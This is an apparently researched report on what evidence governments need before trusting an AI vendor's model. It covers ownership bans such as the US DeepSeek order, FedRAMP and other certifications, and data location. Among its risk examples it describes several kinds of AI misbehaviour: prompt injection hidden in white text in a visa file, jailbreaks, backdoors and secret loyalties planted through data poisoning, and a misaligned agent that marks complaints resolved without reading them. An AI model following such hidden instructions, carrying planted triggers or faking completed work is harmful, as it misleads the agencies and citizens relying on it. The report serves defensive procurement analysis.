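# What evidence should make a government trust an AI vendor's model

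## What a government buys, and what can go wrong

Government procurement of artificial intelligence (AI) covers choosing, buying and overseeing AI models and the products that contain them. The best-known models are large language models, which answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly work as agents that operate other software on a user's behalf. Before signing a contract, officials mostly ask who owns the vendor, which security certificates the service holds, where it stores data and what the vendor will promise in writing. Researchers who study hidden or unintended behaviour instead search models for planted behaviour, test how models act, and examine training records and the developer's safety practices. How well the officials' questions cover the risks depends on what the government buys and what can go wrong with it.

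US federal buying of AI has grown quickly. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) counted 1,743 new federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI from September 2023 to March 2026, up from 489 from January 2022 to September 2023. The later period is 1.5 times as long, so the monthly rate a little more than doubled.

### How a model reaches a government

A purchase may involve two companies. The developer trained the model, and the vendor sells the model, or a service built on it, to the government. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Whoever holds the weights in use can change the model, so the form of purchase matters.

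Agencies in the United States usually seem to use a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's computers and which the agency reaches over a network. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, read 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases. Most were for services, although the office did not choose the 13 to represent the whole government. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it, replace it with a newer version, or rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question) without changing anything on the agency's side. The agency can only send inputs and read outputs, which is called black-box access.

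Agencies often buy AI models through a reseller. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the US government, directs federal buyers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to resellers on its *Buy SI* web page ("SI" stands for super intelligence). Gemini costs $0.47 per agency there and Grok $0.42. A reseller or other intermediary may add its own system prompt or filters, or may fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), so both the intermediary and the developer can change what the agency's staff see. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, cautioned that less information is generally available the further a supplier is from the developer. When an agency buys through a third party, how much it can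 learn or get corrected depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

An agency can also do without a vendor by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy and run, and installing it on its own computers. This gives the agency the most control over its model. Nobody outside can alter or withdraw that copy, and the agency's engineers can fine-tune it as they like. They also have white-box access, meaning they can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. But they usually lack the training data and training code, and nobody is under contract to answer questions about the model. Vought exempted models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence from the memorandum's requirements, and told agencies to set up their own checks before use.

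Governments also acquire AI models inside other products. GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it came with a customer-service chatbot that, according to GAO, the vendor had added without any requirement from the agency. In Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are prioritizing flexibility and cost savings in AI purchases* (2026), a GSA official described wide interest in AI that is part of, or compatible with, tools agencies already use. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports that US states also acquire AI when they renew older technology contracts whose products now include it. In such cases, the seller can switch to another developer's model, or the developer can update the existing one, and the agency may not notice the change.

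Military and intelligence customers sometimes get a copy of a model on a closed network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put them on classified US networks and built custom models for national security customers. Control of such copies became an issue in court in 2026, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. According to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on those networks. In the same filing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that it has no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

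The court sided with the Pentagon, two judges to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would refuse work the department considers authorized. The company's technical claim and the department's fear can both be sound, because a developer without access to a closed network still trains the next version, which the customer will probably want to install.

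### Why a model is harder to check than ordinary software

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules that other programmers can read. The developer of an AI model instead gathers data and writes a training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit the data or score well on some measure of success. The learned behaviour exists only as a very large collection of numbers, and no engineer can tell from reading them everything the model will do. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) calls many AI components only partly interpretable and concludes that buyers need provenance, a record of the data, earlier models and changes that went into a model.

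If reading the weights does not settle the matter, testers cannot settle it by trying every input either, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a request of just 20 words can take 10,000^20, or 10^80, forms. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion billion made sense, 10^62 would remain. Testers therefore try only a sample, and a model that behaves well on the sample may behave differently on other inputs.

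A model can go wrong without any malice. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a model that finds storm and flood damage in aerial and satellite images, and its officials told GAO that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in the training data. A model can even become less reliable while its weights stay the same, because conditions change and no longer match its training data, a problem engineers call drift.

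### Six risks

Some failures can happen only if the vendor is hostile, meaning that it intends harm. Others can happen if the vendor is merely careless or compromised, meaning that an outsider has taken over its systems or recruited its staff. Several can happen even when the vendor has done nothing wrong.

The most familiar risk is exposure of government data. For example, an official might paste a draft sanctions list into a hosted chatbot, and an intruder on the vendor's servers could read it. This can happen if the vendor is careless or compromised, and a hostile vendor could read the list itself. Some safety measures can increase the risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the company keeps data from customers of its Fable model for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.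 The purpose is sensible, but the practice leaves more data with the vendor for an intruder to find. Running a model on the agency's own computers avoids this exposure if the agency guards those computers well.

A vendor may also withdraw or change its service, which could leave a benefits office without the model that runs its helpline. This can happen even when the vendor is not at fault. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day because it saw no other way to comply (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Later that month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had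 lost access too. Anthropic restored access around 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

Outsiders can hijack a model through the material it reads. For example, a visa applicant could hide an instruction in white text in a supporting document, and the model that summarizes the file could follow the instruction and recommend approval. This is called agent hijacking, and the more an agent can do, the more an attacker gains by hijacking it. It can happen without any fault by the vendor, although a careless vendor makes it easier. Jailbreaks are a related problem, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them.

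The risk that most resembles espionage is planted behaviour, where someone trains the model to misbehave under chosen conditions. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone except one country's defence ministry, which gets code with a security hole. Behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present is called a backdoor, and the input is its trigger. A model that steadily favours the interests of some person or group while appearing normal has a secret loyalty. A hostile vendor could plant such behaviour, but *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) also lists insiders and people working for foreign states as possible culprits. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into the training data. Lugo and Davis point out that weights taken from an earlier model can carry a backdoor into a finished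 product, so an honest vendor that was careless about its sources could sell one unknowingly. Researchers have planted such behaviour in experiments, and a later section describes how well other researchers could find it.

Misalignment looks similar from outside, but nobody caused it deliberately. The model has picked up aims or habits in training that its developer did not intend. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might mark them all as resolved without reading them. Pistillo and Stix also use the word for deliberate planting, but the two are worth separating because they call for different evidence. Even careful developers risk misalignment, because nobody yet knows how to train it away reliably. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through a service authorized by FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses the security of cloud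 services. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that this came weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. Even an accurate assessment of the cloud service does not establish what the model running on it will do.

Pistillo and Stix also point out that a model can behave exactly as its developer intended and still work against the agency that uses it, for instance if the developer trained it to protect privacy and the agency wants help with intelligence gathering. The Pentagon had a similar fear about Anthropic. Whether to call this misalignment or a disagreement between customer and supplier is partly a choice of terms, but a frank developer could at least disclose the conflict before the sale.

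The last risk is inaccurate or slanted answers, such as a chatbot giving a claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal. Errors can occur even with a good vendor, though carelessness makes them more frequent. A slant can also be deliberate, and the person who wants it may regard it as a correction. Vought addressed this risk directly by telling US agencies to require in new contracts for language models that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

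These kinds of failure can look the same to an official. A security hole in a piece of code could result from an ordinary mistake, a hijacking, a backdoor, or training that taught the model only to pass tests. The remedies differ, so a buyer needs evidence about what causes failures as well as evidence that they occur.

### What counts as evidence

A check gives evidence of trustworthiness only if a bad model is less likely than a sound one to pass it. Suppose that a share *b* of all models is bad, that a bad model passes with probability *p*, and that a sound one passes with probability *q*. The share of bad models among those that pass is then *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*). The smaller *p* is relative to *q*, the smaller this share and the stronger the evidence. If *p* equals *q*, the share is still *b*, so the buyer has learned nothing from the check.

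The figures below are an illustration. They assume 1,000 models of which 5% are bad; nobody knows the true share.

| Check | Bad models that pass | Sound models that pass | Bad share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Catches 20% of bad models, passes all sound ones | 40 | 950 | about 4% |
| Catches 90% of bad models, passes all sound ones | 5 | 950 | about 0.5% |
| Rejects 20% of bad and sound models alike | 40 | 760 | 5% |

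A buyer who relies on the weak check in the second row is hardly better off than one who checks nothing. The check in the last row rejects 200 models, yet the models that pass are exactly as risky as before, so a check can be hard to pass and expensive without working. Adding a second weak check helps only a little. If it independently catches another 20% of bad models, the bad share falls only to about 3.3%, and if it catches the same ones as the first, it adds nothing.

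"Bad" also has to mean bad in a particular respect. An audit of how a vendor encrypts stored data may be strong evidence about data exposure, but a vendor with excellent encryption can still supply a model with a backdoor, so for planted behaviour the same audit has *p* about equal to *q*. Each type of evidence therefore needs a separate judgment for each of the six risks.

Pistillo and Stix know of several evaluations that can catch a model that misbehaves, but none that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. They compare testing to a background check, in which investigators look for reasons to refuse. A clean result is stronger evidence when the tests were more likely to find a problem, and a vendor that knows the questions in advance can prepare for them. According to GAO, US guidance on buying AI says that agencies running their own evaluations should use data that the vendor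 cannot see and that resemble the real work as closely as possible.

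## Rules on who owns the vendor and where the model was made

An ownership rule lets an official screen a model without testing it. The official looks up the company, and if it is on a list of excluded companies or belongs to an excluded country, the agency does not buy the model. The rule takes little effort to apply, and a developer cannot evade it by training a model to behave well during a test. But a company's exclusion is evidence of a particular fault in its model only if models from excluded companies are more likely than others to have that fault.

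### The US order against DeepSeek

In 2026 the United States applied such a rule to DeepSeek, a privately owned Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights and also runs an app and a hosted service on servers in China. Some agencies had already blocked DeepSeek on their own. On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered all civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and to remove any they had. DHS did not make the order public until October, when it published the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as document 2026-21447. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length.

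The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council to judge whether suppliers endanger national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that people inside or outside government can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and non-public information and may recommend exclusion. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Because the council can use unpublished evidence, DHS may have had further reasons that it did not publish. The process also covers companies from outside China. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* reports that the first published order, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company,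 from purchases by the intelligence agencies.

The DeepSeek order requires civilian agencies to exclude the company and its affiliates from purchasing, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek products from their systems at once or ask for an exception. The order doesn't cover national security systems, but Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek on those that the intelligence agencies use.

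The duty to remove extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". If a company in Texas ran DeepSeek's weights on American servers and sold an agency a tool that sorts citizens' emails, no email would reach China, but on a plain reading the agency would still have to remove the tool. The agency may not know that it has to, since Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, described such third-party products as a major tracking challenge. PilieroMazza describes a standard federal contract clause that forbids contractors to supply excluded products or use them in performing a contract, so a consultancy could not have DeepSeek write code for an agency's website. Private companies and individuals remain free to use DeepSeek in their own affairs (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products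 from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. The application must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other safeguards the agency proposes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides. According to Bot Mutiny, the notice doesn't make clear how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. An agency that found DeepSeek inside a supplier's product in October may have been too late to apply.

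DHS's published reasons mainly concern one of the six risks, exposure of government data. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state's intelligence services extensive access to private companies' systems, and that DeepSeek collects personal details and may track its users. Anything an official types into the app could therefore reach the Chinese government. Mullin also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which could expose the same data to other intruders.

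Besides raising concerns about data, Mullin wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Malware normally means hostile code, which someone could package with a model's files. A backdoor that the developer has trained into the weights is different, but Mullin's wording is broad enough to include it. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports any concern in the order about loss of the service, hijacking, misalignment or slanted answers. The interim safeguards are also mostly about data. Until agencies have removed DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, keep more detailed logs and flag unusual activity. These steps might catch data leaving the agency, but probably not a model that quietly gives bad advice.

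Johnson also notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models, and that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. Security officials have worried about others, including Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Chinese law applies to all three companies, so if legal access to data is the main reason for the order, it is unclear why DHS named only DeepSeek.

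Another accusation against DeepSeek has little to do with the safety of government buyers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused it and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. This may well harm the American developers, but it does not make DeepSeek's models more likely to leak an agency's data. According to Bot Mutiny, the DHS order does not cite the accusation.

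### From "American AI systems" to foreign control

US purchasing rules also contain a general preference for American models. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 that US policy was to buy American and to maximize the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. GSA went further in March 2026 with a draft contract clause that would have required contractors to use "American AI systems".

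It can be hard to say where a model was made. If a Californian company downloads Chinese weights, fine-tunes them in Nevada and sells the result, an official could call the product American because of the company or Chinese because of the weights. Which answer is better depends on the risk. For data exposure, the most important facts are who runs the servers and which government can give that company orders. Who trained the weights, and any earlier model they came from, matters for the risk of planted behaviour.

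GSA revised the clause after two rounds of public comment and put it into effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause now includes requirements on foreign control, which a main contractor normally has to pass on to its suppliers. The contractor does not have to pass them on for a fully open model, whose developer publishes its architecture (the design of the network), weights, code and training data. This exception does not cover open-weight models.

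GSA probably cares less about who controls the developer of a fully open model because outsiders can check the model more easily. With the training data and code, they can search for planted examples and, if they have enough computing power, repeat the training and compare the results. If the developer releases only the weights, outsiders can study only the finished model.

However, the exception is generous. Publication makes a check possible but does not mean that anyone has done one, and nobody is going to read trillions of words of training data. A hostile developer could also publish clean data next to weights trained on something else. To have a good chance of noticing, somebody would have to repeat the training, which would be very expensive for a large model.

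It is less clear how a contractor should meet the requirements for an open-weight model. A contractor can write duties into an agreement with a subcontractor, but when it downloads weights from a public website, it has usually just accepted a standard licence, and the developer may not know that it exists. Some contractors may therefore avoid foreign open-weight models.

Nvidia, which sells many of the chips that run AI models, had asked GSA to pay less attention to origin. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote during the consultation. GSA moved partly in this direction, and subcontractors now take on the clause's duties only if they handle government data. Nvidia profits when customers run more models of any origin, but its principle makes sense for data exposure. It works badly for planted behaviour, because a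 developer that never sees government data could still have trained its model to write insecure code for government users.

### Bans elsewhere and China's own preference

The first government bans on DeepSeek dealt mostly with its app. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of its data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. That month, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices.

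Several US states acted at about the same time. In Virginia, the Governor's *EO 46* bars state employees and contractors from using DeepSeek's applications on state equipment, and bars anyone from using them over the state's wireless networks. It gave employees and contractors until 12 February 2025 to delete any of the applications they had installed. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the executive branch also led the response in Texas and New York. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also keep other Chinese models off state devices.

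A ban on an app cuts a connection to servers in China, but it would hardly affect an American product that contains DeepSeek's weights. The federal order of 2026 does cover such products, so it offers some protection against planted behaviour, which the earlier bans mostly did not. But DHS's published case is still largely about the app and the servers, so the government has not fully explained in public why the order covers more than those.

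The Chinese government responded angrily to the order, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Bot Mutiny. China also favours its own suppliers. Under a State Council notice of September 2025, Chinese agencies that compare bids treat a domestic product as if its price were 20% lower. This rule took effect in January 2026 and covers products in general rather than AI in particular.

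A preference of this kind, including the American one, may serve security, industrial policy or both. "Buy American" helps American companies whether or not their models are safer, so such a rule is weak evidence that the government has found a danger.

### The case for ownership rules

The fullest argument for caution about Chinese models is a joint report published on 20 November 2026 by two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China. It describes a seven-month investigation in which their staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees also received classified briefings. The investigation was about American companies rather than government agencies, but most of the report's arguments apply to both.

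The most basic argument for these rules is that a government could legally compel a developer to act on its behalf. The chairmen write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Even if a developer is honest and its current model passes every test, the Chinese state could order it to hand over its customers' prompts, and the developer might have no lawful way to refuse or to warn anyone. Testing a model cannot show what a government might later force its developer to do. The argument is strongest for data, since DHS described Chinese law as giving the state access to companies' systems. It is plausible that the state could also order a developer to plant a backdoor, but that is a further inference.

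The chairmen also worry about dependence. They write that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described a strategy of using cheap exports to tie users to Chinese technology. Leading Chinese developers run at a heavy loss with state support, which lets them charge prices that American developers struggle to match. Some new licences are already less generous and require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The chairmen also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, an agency could keep using a copy it had downloaded, but would gradually fall behind without later versions.

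Another argument is that it is expensive to remove a product once it is widely used. In 2012 a House committee warned that network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE was a threat, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen make a similar point about DJI, another Chinese company, whose drones federal agencies and police departments had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

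The comparison with AI is only partly convincing. Removing a model doesn't involve taking equipment off masts, and the chairmen themselves estimate that replacing one takes months. Finding a model is harder because, as they point out, someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. This is a good reason to act before a model has spread, but it also makes a ban depend on records that many suppliers do not keep.

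Finally, the chairmen warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This may be the best argument for ownership rules, though it weakens as tests improve. If tests cannot tell bad models from sound ones, a buyer can lower the risk only by choosing which developers to buy from. An agency that cannot detect backdoors might reasonably avoid a developer with both the motive and the opportunity to plant one.

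Some of the chairmen's evidence supports a different conclusion because it concerns what attackers can do with published weights. The chairmen report that a recent open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model that its developer had thought too dangerous for general release. They also describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are real, but attackers can download the weights whether or not a government agency buys the model.

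### Objections

The most important objection is that downloaded weights do not send data back to the developer. A separate program has to run them, and whoever operates that program decides whether it can reach the internet. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on isolated computers does not need a DeepSeek account, the iPhone app or a server in China, so most of the risks that DHS listed disappear. The model itself could still contain planted behaviour or flaws.

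The objection is weaker for agents. If an agency lets a model browse the web or send email, a backdoor could cause the model to pass on data through those tools, so the agency has to restrict the tools as well as the computers.

Insiders, foreign agents and poisoned data threaten domestic developers too, and an American vendor may be selling a foreign model. The House chairmen found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track.

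US officials have not always treated American ownership as sufficient. The Pentagon named Anthropic, a US company, a supply chain risk. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* then advised federal contractors to list where they used the company's products and to plan for a possible exclusion order.

American ownership did not guarantee continued service either. US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models in June 2026. The argument from legal compulsion also applies to American vendors when the buyer is another government. For a ministry in Berlin or Canberra, an American vendor is subject to a foreign government's orders, and those export controls barred the ministry's staff from both models. A government that applied the American reasoning consistently would have to buy models from its own country, and most countries have no developer that can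 compete with the best.

Bans also cost money. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they bring benefits across industry sectors, including lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group has a commercial interest in this argument, since software companies gain directly when the models inside their products are cheap. But the House chairmen largely agree about the price. They found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes the choice that worries them as between expensive or proprietary American models and "cheap,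 capable China-based alternatives".

Some buyers lose more from a ban than others. A US federal agency that can get Gemini for $0.47 loses little by giving up a Chinese chatbot. A state archive that wants to process 50 million scanned pages on its own computers could lose much more, because its alternative may be a weaker model or a large bill.

Such rules may also weaken security, even though they are meant to limit data exposure. If the best open-weight models are off limits, some agencies will turn to a hosted service and send a vendor data that would otherwise have stayed on their own computers. The chairmen propose building up American open-weight models, which would avoid this problem if the models turned out good enough.

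### Which risks ownership bears on

Whether a ban makes purchases safer depends on how much more often the excluded companies' models are bad, which nobody knows. Suppose there are 1,000 models on the market, 200 of them are Chinese, and 50 of the 1,000 contain planted behaviour. If 40 of those 50 are Chinese, a ban on Chinese models leaves 10 bad models among 800, and the bad share falls from 5% to 1.25%. If origin makes no difference, only 10 of the 50 are Chinese. The ban then leaves 40 bad models among 800, so the bad share stays at 5%, and the agency has given up a fifth of the market without making its purchases safer.

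A model's origin probably matters for planted behaviour, because a hostile state has more power over developers at home than over those abroad. It may not matter for other risks. The table below gives a rough judgment of how much ownership by a company under a hostile government affects each risk.

| Risk | Model hosted by that company | Its weights on the agency's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of government data | Strongly | Weakly, if the agency isolates the model |
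| Withdrawal or change of service | Strongly | Weakly for the installed copy, more for later versions |
| Hijacking by outsiders | Weakly | Weakly |
| Planted behaviour | Moderately | Moderately |
| Misalignment | Weakly | Weakly |
| Inaccurate or slanted answers | Moderately on political subjects, otherwise weakly | The same |

Hijacking and misalignment depend mainly on how well the developer trained and protected the model. Some countries' developers may do this worse than others, but an agency learns more by testing the model than by looking up its owner. Testing also works fairly well for detecting slanted answers. Chinese rules require AI services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese model may well give a slanted answer about Taiwan, which an official can check by asking it.

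Planted behaviour, such as a backdoor, is the hardest case. A buyer who knows who owns the vendor has some idea of who might want to plant a backdoor, even before anyone has examined the model. But the buyer can't tell from ownership whether an honest American developer trained its model on data that someone else had poisoned.

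## Security certification and the location of data

A security certificate, unlike ownership, is evidence of how carefully a vendor protects its service, because outsiders have checked the service against a list of precautions. Some governments also want vendors to keep data inside the country, where foreign authorities should find it harder to reach.

### How a service gets a certificate

FedRAMP, which the US government set up in 2011, lets agencies share one security review of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. The process begins with a list of controls, which are specific precautions such as limiting failed attempts to log in. The service's provider puts the controls in place and documents them, then hires an independent assessor to check the service and write a report. FedRAMP reviews the documentation and the report and certifies the service, or "authorizes" it in the older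 vocabulary. Each agency still decides whether to use the service, and the provider has to keep reporting on the service's security.

FedRAMP is replacing its older route, Rev5, with 20x, which relies less on written descriptions and more on automated measurements. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to all providers and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

Certificates come in four classes, from A to D, with the higher classes for more sensitive data, and two certified services may have faced very different scrutiny. Under the rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June, a Class C provider on the 20x route needs at least two automated checks for each security indicator, and a Class D provider needs four. Class B, C and D applicants need an independent assessment from the previous three months. A Class A applicant can rely on a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a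 common commercial audit of a company's security, and can choose whether to have a FedRAMP-recognized assessor check its package.

### What FedRAMP examines in an AI service

In August 2025 FedRAMP began to move some AI services to the front of the queue. To qualify, a service had to offer a conversational AI "designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers", and FedRAMP (2025) set five further criteria. The service must:

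- offer "enterprise-grade features", such as single sign-on, access rights that depend on an employee's role, and real-time analytics;
- "guarantee data separation and protection", so that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission;
- show "demand from at least five CFO Act agencies", a group of 24 large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
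- "be available for government use via the GSA Multiple Award Schedule program", a set of pre-negotiated contracts;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements "within two months of acceptance for prioritization".

Access rights and data separation reduce the chance that the wrong person will read an official's prompts. The other criteria mostly concern demand and readiness. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, described the aim as "prioritizing tech that agencies need and want most", according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). None of the five criteria covers whether the model gives accurate answers, resists hijacking or contains a backdoor.

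The review that follows does not fill this gap. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators in ten groups, on subjects such as staff training, passwords, encryption, logs, backups and incident response. A provider could satisfy all 46 even if its chatbot regularly invented legal deadlines. One indicator requires providers to identify and reduce supply chain risks, which might lead a thorough provider to ask how its model was trained. But the indicator does not mention models, so a provider could also satisfy it by checking only its ordinary software.

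The certificate also covers the service, and the model inside it can change. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had reached the Moderate level, and that agencies could use its most powerful models there, including GPT-5.5. By August government users had GPT-5.6. An agency that read the security package in April learned about logins and encryption, which probably changed little over the summer, but by August its staff were writing memos with a different model.

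An agency might want to add requirements of its own, such as a test for planted behaviour. In a preview of its rules for agencies, FedRAMP (2026) said that agencies must not place additional security requirements on certified services unless the agency's head or a delegate finds "a demonstrable need". This rule makes sense for passwords and encryption, since providers would otherwise face dozens of slightly different checklists, but it makes less sense for model behaviour, which FedRAMP has not examined. An agency could argue that a behavioural test is not a security requirement, or that the need is obvious, but a cautious official may decide not to ask for the test.

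### ISO/IEC 42001 and SecNumCloud

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is specifically about AI. The certification covers an organization's management system, meaning the policies and routines it uses to run its AI work. To pass, a company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. A certification body then reads the company's records and interviews its staff.

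This certification addresses the risks of misalignment and inaccurate answers more directly than anything in FedRAMP, because a company that never looks for such problems should fail. But the auditor examines whether the company has a process for managing risk, and the company largely decides which risks are acceptable. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one trains far more reliable models. A hostile developer could also be certified by keeping excellent records that leave out a backdoor it had planted.

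France's SecNumCloud is closer to FedRAMP. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards it to cloud services that meet a long list of technical and organizational requirements. Version 3.2, from 2022, added rules meant to protect customers from foreign law. The provider must have its registered office in the European Union, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together. A FedRAMP certificate or a SecNumCloud qualification can be good evidence about encryption, but the assessments don't include testing a model. Only SecNumCloud is meant to prevent American courts from obtaining the data.

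### Where data lies and whose law reaches it

A data-location rule can cover storage alone, or also processing and access by support staff. If it covers only storage, a vendor hosting a model could still store a ministry's chat history in Frankfurt but send requests to another continent when its German computers are busy, or let an engineer abroad read logs to fix a fault.

Even a strict rule does not settle which government can demand the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even data they store abroad, according to ActuIA. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. A senator asked whether he could guarantee under oath that the data would never go to the US government without France's explicit agreement. Heise online's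 *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public bodies. "No," Carniaux replied, "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before," Kunert reported for The Register.

Moving the servers to France does not remove the legal exposure in his answer, but he was talking about a possibility. A mayor's office is more likely to lose data through a stolen password than through an American court order. For a foreign ministry preparing trade talks with Washington, the legal risk may be larger.

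Encryption can help if only the customer holds the keys, because a provider forced to hand over files can then hand over only scrambled ones. This works well for an archive but less well for a hosted model, which has to process readable text to answer questions about it. Special hardware can shield the text from the provider's staff during processing, but the customer then has to trust the hardware and whoever set it up.

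### The European Commission's sovereignty score

In October 2025 the European Commission turned these concerns into a scoring system, the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, and used it to buy cloud services for EU institutions. The framework places each service on one of five Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEALs).

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No sovereignty | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control, entirely under non-EU law |
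| SEAL-1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU companies keep exclusive control |
| SEAL-2 | Data sovereignty | EU law applies, but non-EU companies have indirect control and important dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | Technological sovereignty | EU law applies, and non-EU companies have only marginal control |
| SEAL-4 | Full digital sovereignty | The EU has complete control, with no critical dependency on anyone outside it |

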